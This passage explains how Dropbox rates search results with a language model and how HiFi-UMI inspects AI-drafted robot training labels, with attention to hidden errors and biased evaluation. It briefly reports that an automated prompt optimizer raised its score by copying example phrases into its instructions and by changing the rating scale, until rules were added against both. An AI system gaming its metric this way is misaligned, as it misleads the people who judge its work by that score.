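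People also review cases where the language model's ratings conflict with what users do, such as when users keep clicking on a document that it rated as irrelevant. Unlike ordinary disagreement sampling, this compares the model's ratings with evidence from outside the models. At Dropbox, for example, "diet sprite" is the name of an internal tool for managing staff performance. Several language models might all take it for a drink, but employees looking for the tool would click on the right document. Dropbox now lets the language model look up unfamiliar terms before it rates a document.

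However, clicks are not fully independent. Meyerzon notes that the existing ranking influences them, and users can't click on a document ranked too low for them to see. A ranking error could therefore prevent the clicks that would reveal it, much as uncertainty sampling leaves a model's confident mistakes in the pool.

A follow-up, *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026), describes how a program rewrote the instructions for a cheaper language model, using the differences between the model's ratings and people's. The model's error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 8.83 to 4.86. If 100 is the largest possible squared error, the typical gap between the model's rating and a person's fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. The cheaper model also let Dropbox label 10 to 100 times as much data for the same money.

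In early attempts, the program improved its score partly by copying names and phrases from the examples into the instructions, which did not help with new searches. It also sometimes changed the rating scale to 1 to 3. Wang and Meyerzon added rules against both. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' AI agents improved much more on the conversations they had studied than on new ones.

Dropbox uses the language model's ratings both to train its search system and to evaluate it. If the same mistake appeared in both sets of ratings, the search system would score higher the more closely it learned that mistake. A lasting set of human-reviewed ratings could expose the mistake, though Meyerzon's reason for keeping one is that instructions, models and products all change. The published figures measure how closely the language model matches human-reviewed ratings, not whether Dash's users found better documents.

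### Sampled inspection of robot training data

*HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a system for training robots on recordings of people doing tasks with sensor-equipped grippers on their hands. The project has processed more than 20,000 hours of recordings. An AI model divides each recording into steps, drafts a description of each step and attaches a confidence score. People then inspect a sample, focusing on low-confidence drafts and recordings that automatic checks flagged.

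The paper reports that about 96% of recordings are usable. This figure combines two automatic tests, each with a pass rate of about 98%. One checks whether software can reconstruct the hand movements, and the other checks whether a simulated robot can repeat them. Neither checks the descriptions, so a recording can pass both tests even if the AI model confidently labels "closing the drawer" as "opening the drawer", and inspectors have no particular reason to look at it. The paper's other quality figures cover the accuracy of positions, timing and the gripper, so the error rate of the labels is unknown.

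The inspectors' corrections alone would overstate the error rate in the other recordings, because they come mostly from suspicious ones. But the system stores where each label came from, whether a person reviewed it, and what that person changed. If the inspectors also checked some recordings at random, the team could use this information to estimate the error rate among confident labels and trace a recurring mistake to the recordings it had affected.
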